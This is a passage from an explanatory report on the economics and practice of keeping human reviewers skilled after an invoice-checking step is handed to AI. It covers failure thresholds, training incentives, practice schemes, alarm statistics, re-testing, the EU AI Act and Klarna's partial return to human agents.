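| AI with a reviewer out of practice | $72,000 | 193 | $386,000 | $458,000 |
| AI with a reviewer in practice | $120,000 | 83 | $166,000 | $286,000 |

Missed faults cost more than labour in every row, so a director who compared only wages would choose the AI alone and pay almost twice as much as necessary. The table leaves out false alarms, which could change the ranking if the AI raises many of them. The firm may also underestimate the reviewer's time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 software developers using AI. Their teams accepted 98% more code changes but spent 91% more time reviewing them, and delivered finished software no faster.

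Each extra month that a failure episode goes unnoticed adds 84 missed faults with the AI alone, 59 with the reviewer who is out of practice and 25 with the one in practice. If the episode lasted three months, the AI alone would miss 444 faults in the year, compared with 360 for the clerks.

The firm might also have to take the step back for good, for example because the vendor closes. Suppose the returning clerks catch 60% of faults at first and improve steadily to 85% over six months. They would miss about 150 more faults than clerks in full practice, which would cost $300,000. A 5% chance of this each year would add $15,000 to the expected yearly cost. Six months is a guess, and the accountants who lost their depreciation software probably took longer to recover.

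### How often the AI can fail

The director may not know how often to expect a failure episode, but can work out how often is too often. The AI alone misses 16 faults in a normal month and 100 in a failure month, and the clerks miss 30 in either. If f is the share of months with a failure, the AI and the clerks miss equally many when:

16 + 84f = 30, so f = 14 ÷ 84, or one month in six

If failures are more frequent than that, the AI alone misses more invoices than the clerks do. With a reviewer at 30%, the threshold is about one month in three. With a reviewer at 70%, the firm would miss no more invoices than with the clerks, even if every month were a failure month.

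The clerks' wages cost as much as six or seven missed faults a month. If the firm also counts those wages, the threshold for the AI alone rises to about one month in four, excluding AI fees.

### What practice is worth

With one episode a year, a reviewer at 70% instead of 30% prevents about 110 missed faults, worth about $221,000. Practice costs $48,000. The firm can find the break-even point by dividing the cost of practice by the number of misses it prevents:

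$48,000 ÷ (276 faults missed by the AI × 0.40 gain in catch rate) ≈ $435 per miss

Practice pays for itself if a missed fault costs more than about $435. About 70 of the 110 prevented misses come in the eleven ordinary months. In a year without a failure, practice would still prevent 77 misses and would break even at $625 per missed fault.

The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that checking 1,000 invoices a month would keep the reviewer's catch rate at 70%. Nobody has measured how much practice an invoice reviewer needs. If practice raised her catch rate only from 30% to 40%, it would prevent about 28 misses a year, worth $55,000, and would barely cover its cost. The firm would lose money if the gain were less than about nine percentage points.

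One reviewer can open at most half of the approved invoices, so she could catch 70% of the AI's misses only if simple rules or a second AI sent her the riskiest ones. If the firm needed a second full-time reviewer to reach 70%, keeping both in practice would still cost about $100,000 a year less than relying on one reviewer who is out of practice.

The $2,000 matters just as much, and it should be the firm's loss after refunds. If the firm recovered 80% of a typical $2,000 overpayment, each miss would cost $400, and practice would cost more than it saved.

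### Why a firm may spend too little on skill

Even if practice is worth the money, a manager could easily cancel it. This year's budget lists the $48,000 as wages for checking invoices that the AI has already processed. It doesn't show the benefit, because the firm doesn't know about a fault that everyone has missed. The manager can report a saving at once, and may have moved to another job before the reviewer's skill fades.

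The first results will probably be encouraging too, because the first reviewer is a former clerk with years of practice. A Brookings article calls this kind of skill "borrowed expertise".

Many managers already know that automation can erode human skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they had already seen deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. But a manager who expects the loss may still leave someone else to pay for preventing it.

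The standard explanation, which the economist Gary Becker gave in 1962, is that a worker who learns a skill other employers also want can leave for one of them or demand a higher wage to stay. The firm therefore gets little back from the training, and in a competitive market workers pay for it themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Much of a clerk's skill, such as comparing an invoice with a contract, is useful in any company, though some of it, such as knowing which supplier tends to bill twice, is useful only to the current employer.

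There is some evidence that employers do poach people who have learned on the job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a study of a large American company in which young software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues. They later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to hire them away. Those firms got some of the benefit of the senior engineers' time, which the original company had paid for.

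*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a model in which competition pushes firms to automate more than is good for the economy as a whole. Some regulators don't leave it to firms to maintain workers' skills. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), American rules require licensed nuclear operators to train periodically in simulators, because automated plants seldom give them a chance to use their emergency skills.

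### Trainees who pay with routine work

Many professions got around Becker's problem by having trainees do useful work while they learned. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes a law firm that bills a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. Those fees cover her salary, so the firm has less to lose if she leaves. If an AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to train her without that income.

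Garicano and Rayo (2025) analyse this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, they start by assuming that a novice has no money to pay an expert for training and can't simply promise to pay later. She pays by working for less than her work is worth. An earlier Kellogg Insight article points out that the expert has a reason to teach slowly, because he gets her cheap labour for as long as the training lasts.

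AI affects the bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so a novice has nothing to offer until she can do better than the AI. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes the training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo compare these effects with what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI

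If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and the training gets shorter. Further improvements in AI could then make the career unviable.

Invoice checking has a low ratio, about 1.08 if we count only faults caught. The AI catches 184 of 200 faults, so a novice who just beats it catches 185, and a perfect clerk would catch 200. This doesn't prove that training clerks would lose money, because the theory guarantees success above e but doesn't guarantee failure below it. The ratio also compares only ordinary output, so it leaves out the value of being able to take over when the AI fails. But it suggests that the firm can't expect the trainees' daily work to cover the cost of training them in invoice checking, and would have to pay separately to keep the skill as a backup.

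Others could share the cost of training. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for a time after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants and loans. Silicon Continent reports that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Another Brookings article warns that if nobody else pays, young people will have to pay for extra degrees or expensive courses of doubtful quality.

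Ide models how automation affects skill across a whole economy. In the model, each novice works with one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. Each working expert has several novices, so the best experts' methods spread. When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they would have hired instead find jobs with less able experts, and later teach poorer methods to their own novices.

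Output therefore jumps when the automation arrives and grows more slowly afterwards. With the values Ide uses as an illustration, it rises by about 68% at first. After three generations of novices, it is roughly what it would have been without the extra automation, and from then on it is lower. The experts have no reason to prevent this. Novices would pay to learn from the best of them, but they have no money and their wages can't go below zero, so the experts ignore much of the value of the training places they cut.

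The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts enough time to take on more projects and more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI suggests this isn't happening. In one study he cites, firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, with no change for senior staff. But a Danish study found little effect on earnings. The model is about whom novices learn from, and research on AI and junior jobs does not yet show this for the displaced juniors.

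### A sensible choice that leads to lower output

A manager can foresee the loss of skill, weigh it correctly and still accept it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show how. In their model, a worker's skill grows towards her full potential when she works unaided and fades when she uses AI. If she uses AI for a constant share of her work, her skill eventually settles at:

long-run skill = full potential × (1 − share of work done with AI)

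Someone who uses AI half the time is assumed to end up with half her potential skill. This assumption is severe, but the argument doesn't depend on such heavy use.

Suppose a worker produces 100 units a year and an AI helps beginners and experts equally. With one set of parameter values that fits the model, the best choice is to use the AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises at once to about 111, then declines as her skill fades. It drops below 100 after nearly seven years and settles at about 98. The decision-maker values early output more than later output, so the early gain outweighs the small permanent loss.

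A manager who expects to stay for three years will care even less about the decline. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, such a manager has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill ends up at 75% of its potential instead of 86%. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when the manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over her career than if the firm had never adopted AI. They suggest tying part of managers' pay to their workers' skill several years later.

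The model also predicts that if an AI helps a team's beginners much more than it helps the experts, the experts may keep practising and reach their full potential while the beginners rely on the AI until they have no skill left.

These results come from equations, with numbers Caosun and Aral chose as illustrations. They calculate that a worker who stops using AI recovers half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years, but this estimate depends on the learning rate they picked. The man who retrained himself to type in 11 days was far quicker. They also assume that using AI always reduces skill, which doesn't fit the customer-support workers who were still faster when their AI broke down. Their model has no sudden failures, so it leaves out the main reason an invoice firm would want to keep a skilled reviewer.

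*Managing the Human Fallback* does include failures. A firm in that model can keep up its workers' skill by involving them in the work, at some cost to current output. If workers can't change employers, it makes no difference to this decision how good the AI's work is when it functions, because the firm needs their skill only when it doesn't. The model also puts a figure on how much harder skill is to keep when failures are rare. To hold a worker's skill steady, the firm has to involve her in this share of the work:

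share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill fades and φ is how fast involvement builds it. One of the paper's illustrations sets γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. At those rates, she must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The invoice firm's practice covers 10% of invoices. The comparison is loose, because the rates are only examples and reviewing also counts as involvement, but it is a reason to doubt that 1,000 invoices a month would be enough.

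When workers can leave, the model's outcome depends on how much they care about what a job will teach them. If they care little, firms spend less on skill, as Becker would expect. If they care a lot, a firm may offer more practice to attract them. It will then tend to favour its more skilled workers, whereas a firm that only wanted a backup would concentrate on the weakest, who have the most to gain.

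Everyone in this model knows when the AI has failed. At the invoice firm, the reviewer has to spot the failures herself, which takes skill. The model therefore probably undervalues skill in work where failures are easy to miss.

### When to let a skill go

Some skills are not worth the effort of keeping. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, they also cite evidence that people who habitually rely on satellite navigation lose spatial memory faster. Caosun and Aral give data entry and standard letters as examples of work where full automation is better even in the long run, because the AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person would.

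Losing one skill can also leave a person with a better job. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on workers depends on whether the remaining tasks need more expertise or less. A clerk who stops matching prices may become more valuable if she spends her time negotiating with suppliers, but probably won't if she only forwards the AI's queries.

A firm can reasonably let a skill go if the AI is reliably better than its people, the AI's failures are easy to see and reverse, and the firm has another way to catch them. The invoice firm should test each condition, because it is easy to assume all three hold after a few good months.

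**Is the AI reliably better?** The shadow run showed that the AI beats the clerks in a normal month, but one month gives almost no information about how often failure episodes occur. Even a full year without one is weak evidence that they are rare. If the AI failed in one month out of six, it would do no better than the clerks, yet it would still have an 11% chance of twelve good months in a row. The firm would need about 17 good months in a row to rule out that failure rate with the usual 95% confidence, assuming that a failure in one month doesn't change the chance of failure in another. It would also need to check that those months really were good. A major update from the vendor could make the earlier months irrelevant.

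**Are failures visible and reversible?** This depends on the kind of mistake. The firm can pay a wrongly blocked invoice a few days late, but it can recover a double payment only after somebody notices it, and money paid to a fraudster may be gone within hours. The firm can check how many past faults it discovered within a month and how much money it recovered. It should include faults found by independent checks as well as those its clerks caught, or it will overestimate how visible faults are.

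A second AI might replace the reviewer as the check on the first. If the two AIs' errors were as correlated as researchers have measured in other tasks, about five to seven faulty invoices would get past both in a normal month. If only the first AI failed in the episode, the firm would pay 71 to 93 faulty invoices a year, about as many as with a reviewer who is in practice, and it would not need to pay for her review or practice. If both failed together for a month, it would pay 155 to 177, still fewer than with a reviewer who is out of practice. If they failed together for three months, it would pay about 350, compared with 311 with the out-of-practice reviewer. The firm can test for shared failures by giving both AIs the same altered layouts and forged bills.

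Outside bookkeepers are another possible backup, and the firm can test them with a batch of old invoices that have known faults. It should repeat the test from time to time, because other companies may be automating the same work and the bookkeepers may have stopped checking invoices too. Caosun and Aral point out that if many firms let the same skill fade, expertise declines across the economy, and no single firm has a reason to prevent it.

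The firm can decide differently for different kinds of invoice. For small bills from long-standing suppliers that refund overpayments, it could rely on a second AI and simple rules, and accept that its staff will forget how to check such bills. For large bills and those from new suppliers, it has good reason to keep people in practice until the AI has a longer record and the firm has tested another check that works when the AI fails.

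## Keeping skill in use and re-testing after the handover

Suppose the invoice firm hands the step to the AI and decides to keep its reviewer in practice. It plans to have her and a colleague check 1,000 invoices a month by hand, at a cost of $48,000 a year. There are other ways to keep a skill in use, some much cheaper, but there is no good evidence that any of them works for office staff.

### Regular hand work

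Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and thought they would then have to provide simulator practice.

Manual practice is easier to arrange in an office than in a plant. The firm picks invoices at random, and the reviewer and her colleague check them without seeing the AI's decisions. The AI also processes these invoices, and the firm holds payment on any that the AI or a person flags. The practice therefore doesn't cause extra faulty payments, and its main drawback is the time it takes.

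Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). The agency advises airlines to encourage more hand flying on normal flights, including the whole departure and arrival at least occasionally. The captain decides when it is sensible, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. An earlier FAA safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), gave much the same advice. Both documents warn against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

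The invoice firm's quota of this kind is 1,000 invoices a month, which is a guess. But the firm can't let the reviewer choose when to practise, the way an airline lets a captain, because she would probably pick quiet days and simple invoices. The firm would then learn little from her results about the month's work. It could start by giving her a fixed share of the invoices, chosen at random, then test her skill regularly and increase the share if her scores fall.

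European regulators also want airlines to adjust their policy to the results. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) supports practice but is warier than the FAA about extensive hand flying on commercial flights. It advises airlines to track how often and how far pilots stray from their usual precision, to help weigh the benefits of hand flying against the drawbacks.

Records of practice can't replace such measurements. In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots brush up on manual flying. AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* quotes the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who later found that the agency had not evaluated whether pilots' manual flying time had increased. Even an increase would have shown only that pilots were practising, not that they were keeping their skill. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training*, which asked airlines what they had done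 about the 2017 alert, has the same limitation.

Asking people to rate their own skills is no better. The inspector general cited studies in which pilots tended to overestimate their manual flying skills, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying*.

The kind of practice matters too. The 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues still had good physical control but often lost track of the flight. The FAA similarly reports a pattern of weak cognitive skills in hand-flying errors during abnormal events. If the reviewer at the invoice firm only practises matching prices with orders, this may preserve the part of the job that is least likely to fade. The reviewer should also practise following up missing pages, phoning suppliers and deciding what to do about a disputed bill.

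The most encouraging evidence for regular unaided work is the study of Japanese endoscopists, who kept working in rooms without AI and did not get worse over three years. But the study wasn't designed to show whether the unaided work was the reason.

### Days without the AI

The firm could instead switch the AI off for one day a month. The firm receives about 500 invoices a working day, so at six minutes each the staff would need 50 hours to check them. It would need seven people to finish on time. Each day without the AI would cost about $2,000, or $24,000 a year for all twelve.

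Having staff work a whole day without AI tests more than their ability to check an invoice. They might discover that nobody remembers how to release a held payment, or that the purchasing department now sends its price changes only to the AI. The firm would also have to block other AI tools that day, or some staff may paste the invoices into a chatbot.

The drawback is that people know the AI will be available again the next day, so they can put difficult invoices aside. A manager can also choose a quiet date. The firm can prevent this by picking the date at random and counting the invoices left over.

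Joona Ruissalo worked on the study of the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to track depreciation. In an interview in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025), he recommends training environments without automation and workshops where employees solve unusual cases together. Both proposals are sensible, but the interview gives no test results for them. The Polish endoscopists had many days without AI and their detection rate still fell, although changes in their patients may explain it.

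### Practising on old and forged invoices

An office simulator can be simple. The firm restores past invoices to the way the clerks first saw them, adds some forgeries, and asks the reviewer to find the faults. If she checks 50 invoices at six minutes each, a session costs about $200. Four sessions a year for two people would cost $1,600, plus the time to prepare the cases.

Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that operators needed a realistic one only to learn fast, accurate reactions. An invoice clerk doesn't need fast reactions. But Bainbridge also distinguished between two kinds of fault. Simple pictures can be enough to train operators on faults they can recognise from a steady set of readings. For faults that appear only as the readings change, operators need a simulator that changes over time.

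Some faults also show up only across several invoices. A reviewer can spot a wrong price in a single file, but not a supplier who raises prices slightly every month or splits a large bill to stay below an approval limit. The practice set should therefore include several months of invoices from the same supplier.

A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge proposed training people in general problem-solving strategies, using rare events that the trainer knew about and the trainee didn't. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. For example, a trainer at the invoice firm could remove a purchase order from the file and see whether the reviewer can work out from other records what the firm ordered.

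The exercises also have to change. The FAA notes that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that their performance may not reflect their underlying skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. If the invoice firm used the same 50 invoices every quarter, the reviewer's score would improve because she remembered the answers.

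If the director dropped the monthly hand work because these sessions cost so little, the reviewer would check only 200 invoices a year without AI instead of about 6,000, and would always know that someone had planted faults in them. Bainbridge warned that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because operators who rarely have to step in get almost no practice on the job.

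### Answering before the AI does

The firm could hide the AI's decision on some invoices until the reviewer has recorded her own. She then has to look for faults herself, and she learns of any disagreement with the AI immediately, while she still remembers the invoice.

This takes as long as doing the work by hand, so the firm can't do it for every approval. She may also give a careless first answer if she expects the AI to correct it, so the firm should score that answer separately from the final one. The separate score also gives the firm a record of her unaided performance.

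In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they kept about two thirds of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Since all of them answered first, the study can't show that doing so helped. It also didn't track their skill over time.

A less demanding version is to ask the reviewer for a reason whenever she accepts the AI's decision. Ruissalo recommends doing this regularly, along with audits in which staff must justify outputs. But Bainbridge observed that when plant managers made operators write a log to keep them attentive, people could write down numbers without noticing what they were. A reviewer could also type "matches order" a hundred times a day without checking. The request would be more useful if she had to give a fact found only in the documents, such as the quantity the warehouse received.

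Ruissalo also recommends software that explains its outputs, although the accountants rarely opened the explanations in theirs.

### Planting faults without losing trust

Besides measuring the reviewer's catch rate, planted faults can help her stay alert and let her practise on kinds of fault she rarely meets.

Airport security uses the same idea. Software inserts a false image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag, then displays a message that the image was false. Screeners see threats much more often than passengers carry them, and they get immediate feedback and a record of their hits and misses. But a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the software's collection of images, so a screener who scores well could still miss a kind of weapon that isn't in the collection.

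Bainbridge discussed raising the rate of events to keep the operator's attention from fading, but warned that if managers do this by artificially making the computer fail more often, the operator will stop trusting it. She described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made all the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

The invoice firm could cause this problem by accident. The AI misses about 16 faults in a normal month. If the firm secretly planted 50 more, the AI would appear to miss about four times as many, and the reviewer might start rechecking everything. Planting five a month would make much less difference. The firm should also tell her that it plants faults, and point out each one soon after her review, whether or not she caught it. She can then learn from the planted faults without counting them against the AI.

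A reviewer who accepts nearly all of the AI's output may benefit from trusting it somewhat less. But her trust should depend on how often the AI really fails, and the firm can give her that figure directly.

### Work set aside for newcomers

A recruit needs far more practice than a former clerk. The firm could set aside 3,000 invoices for each recruit to check over the first three months, or about 50 a day. At six minutes each, this would take 300 hours and cost $12,000 in wages. An experienced colleague would also have to spend time explaining the recruit's mistakes.

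About 60 of those 3,000 invoices would be faulty. The trainer could replace some of the sound ones with faulty invoices from the past, but not too many, because recruits also need to see plenty of ordinary ones. Old invoices with known answers are best for feedback, because on live ones the trainer would sometimes have to investigate whether the recruit or the AI was right.

The experiment in Turkish schools suggests that any AI the recruits use during this period should give hints instead of answers. To check whether the training works, the firm can test the recruits without AI after six months and compare their scores with those of earlier recruits at the same stage, if it kept them.

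The firm should leave this work out of its productivity targets so that managers don't hand it to the AI. It also needs to start the training while some experienced clerks are still there to teach.

### The hand-checked sample as an alarm

The firm can also use the 1,000 invoices that the reviewer and her colleague check each month to see whether the AI has started to fail. When one of them finds a fault in an invoice the AI approved, someone confirms it against the order, the contract and the delivery record, and the firm then counts it as an AI miss.

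A 10% sample contains about 20 faulty invoices a month. For the firm to find an AI miss, the AI has to miss the fault and a checker has to catch it:

p = (1 − AI's catch rate) × checkers' catch rate

In a normal month, the AI catches 92%. If the checkers still catch 85%, p is 0.08 × 0.85, or 0.068, and they will find between one and two AI misses on average. If the AI's catch rate falls to 50%, p rises to 0.425 and they will find eight or nine. The chance of finding exactly k among 20 faulty invoices is:

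(number of ways to choose k from 20) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Suppose the firm raises an alarm when the checkers find five or more AI misses in a month. Adding up the chances for every k from 5 to 20 gives these results:

| AI's catch rate (invented figures) | Checkers' catch rate | Chance of an alarm in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 85% | About 1% |
| 80% | 85% | About 24% |
| 50% | 85% | About 97% |
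| 50% | 75% | About 92% |
| 50% | 50% | About 59% |

With the checkers' catch rate at 85%, the firm would have a false alarm about once every eight or nine years and would detect nearly every collapse in the month it happened. If the catch rate had dropped to 50%, the firm would miss about four in ten collapses in the first month. It would also have fewer false alarms, so nothing would seem wrong.

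The rule often misses smaller declines. An AI that has fallen to 80% is worse than the original clerks, but it would set off the alarm in only about one month in four, so the firm should also look at the total over six months or a year.

These calculations assume that a checker is as likely to catch a fault the AI missed as one it caught, and that one miss does not make another more likely. In the shadow run, the clerks caught 86% of the faults that the AI caught but only 75% of those it missed, so the 92% in the table may be more realistic than the 97%. If a new kind of fraud fools both the AI and the checkers, the firm may get no alarm. The table also assumes exactly 20 faulty invoices in the sample. Because the number varies from month to month, the 97% should be about 93% and the 59% about 56%.

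The firm can keep a running count instead of waiting for the end of the month. During a collapse, the checkers would find about two AI misses a week, so the count could reach five within three weeks. The director should decide beforehand what the firm will do at that point. The firm might hold payments to the suppliers involved, look for a common cause, and check more of the AI's recent approvals before deciding whether to switch it off.

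Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where people had to notice a rare event quickly, and asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working. The invoice firm has this problem because its alarm depends on two people's skill. It can test them by planting a few faults in the hand-checked sample, and by counting how many of the faults the AI catches they also find on their own. The AI should query about 18 of the 20 faulty invoices in each sample, and checkers with the clerks' old skill would find about 16 of those. If they find only nine, the firm has reason to doubt their skill even though the AI is working well. This second test slightly overstates their skill, because it covers only faults the AI can detect.

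### Keeping two baselines

The hand-checked sample also gives the firm a current human baseline, which it should keep alongside the original 85%. The original figure is the performance the firm gave up when it automated the step, and each later AI has to meet it. The current figure is an estimate of how well the remaining people would do if they took over tomorrow.

If the AI were compared only with the current baseline, it would seem to improve as people's skill faded. The original baseline alone would not show whether clerks in full practice could still catch 85% if the invoices changed.

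The firm can separate these effects by having today's checkers also work through some of the invoices from the original test. In this invented result, their catch rate has fallen for two reasons:

| People and invoices (invented figures) | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Original clerks on the original invoices | 85% |
| Today's checkers on the original invoices | 80% |
| Today's checkers on today's invoices | 72% |

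On the same invoices, today's people score five points lower than the original clerks did. They score another eight points lower on today's invoices, which suggests that the work has become harder. If the AI now scores 80% on today's invoices, it is below the original baseline of 85% but above the current one of 72%. If the harder work had also lowered the original clerks' score by eight points, they might have scored about 77% on today's invoices, so the AI's score doesn't prove that the handover was a mistake.

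The firm would need many faulty invoices to be confident about differences this small. A year of hand-checked samples contains about 240, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

It also needs correct answers that don't come from the checkers. Having two other people recheck every invoice in the sample at the same speed would cost another $96,000 a year. A cheaper way is to settle the disagreements between the checkers and the AI every month, and search suppliers' statements and refunds for faults that both missed. Once a year, outside bookkeepers could recheck part of the sample against the reference standard, including some invoices that both the AI and the checkers approved.

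### When to test again

The test before launch compared one version of the AI with the people who worked there at the time, on the invoices of that period. The firm should repeat it when the AI, the staff or the invoices change.

A new model is the most obvious reason to re-test. Ruissalo points out in the interview with Athow that instructions that have long worked can stop working when a developer replaces the underlying model. The vendor's contract should require notice of updates. The firm needed 470 faulty invoices for its non-inferiority test, and the 10% sample would take nearly two years to collect that many, so the firm can't wait for live results. It can test the new version on a private archive of scored invoices before letting that version make decisions, and then compare the old and new versions on live work for a few weeks. The hand-checked sample adds about 20 faulty invoices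 a month, which helps keep the archive up to date.

An archive of old invoices is less useful when the inputs change. If the firm changes its scanning software or takes on a large supplier with an unfamiliar layout, it should temporarily check many more of the affected invoices by hand. It must analyse these separately from the random sample, or the alarm rule will no longer work as calculated.

If the reviewer leaves, her replacement should work through a batch with known faults before taking over, and the firm should start a new record of planted faults for that person. The firm should also test anyone returning from a long absence. The FAA advises airlines to set out how pilots should regain their manual skills after both short and long absences.

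### The legal requirement for competent overseers

The EU AI Act will soon require organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Organisations will also have to give these people the support they need and monitor how the system operates.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems. In July, the European Union published a regulation that moved that date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

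Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. An AI that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that checks suppliers' invoices probably would not. The same regulation also softened a separate duty on all organisations using AI to ensure their staff understand it.

Article 26 doesn't specify how to test competence or how much practice an overseer needs. The share of recently planted faults that a former clerk catches would be better evidence that she can still do the job than her ten years of experience.

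### Rehearsing the return to human work

The firm also needs to find out whether its staff could take over the step again. Esko Penttinen, another of the researchers who studied the accounting firm, suggests in the same interview that companies ask how likely a tool is to become unavailable suddenly and which of their own decisions might put it at risk. At the accounting firm, the managers themselves had removed the software.

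Staff numbers are easy to underestimate. On a day without AI, three clerks in full practice could handle the invoices, but the firm would now need seven people. With only the reviewer and her colleague, it would fall behind by 350 invoices a day, or 1,750 in a working week.

The firm should therefore keep a list of former clerks in other departments and agree with their managers when it can call on the clerks. It could also decide in advance which invoices to check first. For example, it could use simple rules to approve small bills from trusted suppliers and have people check everything else.

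People on the list may no longer be able to do the work even if they still have the skill, for example because the firm has closed their accounts in the ordering system or removed their authority to approve payments. They also need records they can read without the AI, such as price lists, contracts, notes of phone calls and a list of bills already paid. The accounting firm had a gap in its records after it dropped its depreciation software.

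A rehearsal could start with staff talking through a failure and checking that their passwords work. They could then process every invoice on one of the days without AI. If that goes reasonably well, the firm could run the step by hand for a week, at a cost of about $10,000. An unannounced start would be a fairer test, since a real failure may give no warning. The AI can keep working in the background so that the firm can hold any invoice the AI flags and avoid paying for people's mistakes.

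The firm should record the backlog, the time per invoice and the catch rate each day. If people take six minutes an invoice on Monday and four by Friday, the firm will have some evidence of how quickly they regain speed. But a week contains only about 50 faulty invoices, enough for only a rough estimate of accuracy. A week is also too short to measure how long a full recovery would take, although it could be long enough to show that the assumption of six months is far too optimistic.

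### Klarna's partial return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often described as having replaced people with AI and then had to bring them back. In 2024, it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024) that the agents worked for outside suppliers, and that Klarna had needed about 3,000 of them on average but now needed a little more than 2,000. He said the company closely monitored whether the AI made fewer and less severe mistakes than people.

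In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he wanted customers to know they could always speak to a person. The company began testing a service in which people worked remotely and chose their own hours. The service had two agents at that point.

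This was a smaller reversal than many headlines implied. A spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was also still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, so human service had never ended. The AI also took on more work, and by late 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025).

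The effect on quality is harder to establish. Klarna said that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the AI and was on a par with satisfaction with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI couldn't handle more complicated questions.

Both accounts could be true, because the AI and the agents were doing different work. Siemiatkowski said that AI often handled basic requests, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people, while customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled agent (March, 2025, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). If the AI gets the easy questions and people get the hard ones, equal satisfaction scores don't show that they are equally good. The average could also stay steady while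 service got worse for the minority with difficult problems.

Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off representatives with valuable knowledge of the company. Siemiatkowski has since said on a podcast that nobody at Klarna lost their job, and that the company used fewer outside agents and didn't replace people who left (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). By then, Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers as part-time agents, and he said their satisfaction scores were "through the roof".

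None of these reports suggests that Klarna's agents had forgotten how to do the work, so the case is not evidence of deskilling. Klarna could try a new kind of human service with two agents because thousands of others were still answering customers. An invoice firm with two people whose skills are in practice would have much less time to experiment.
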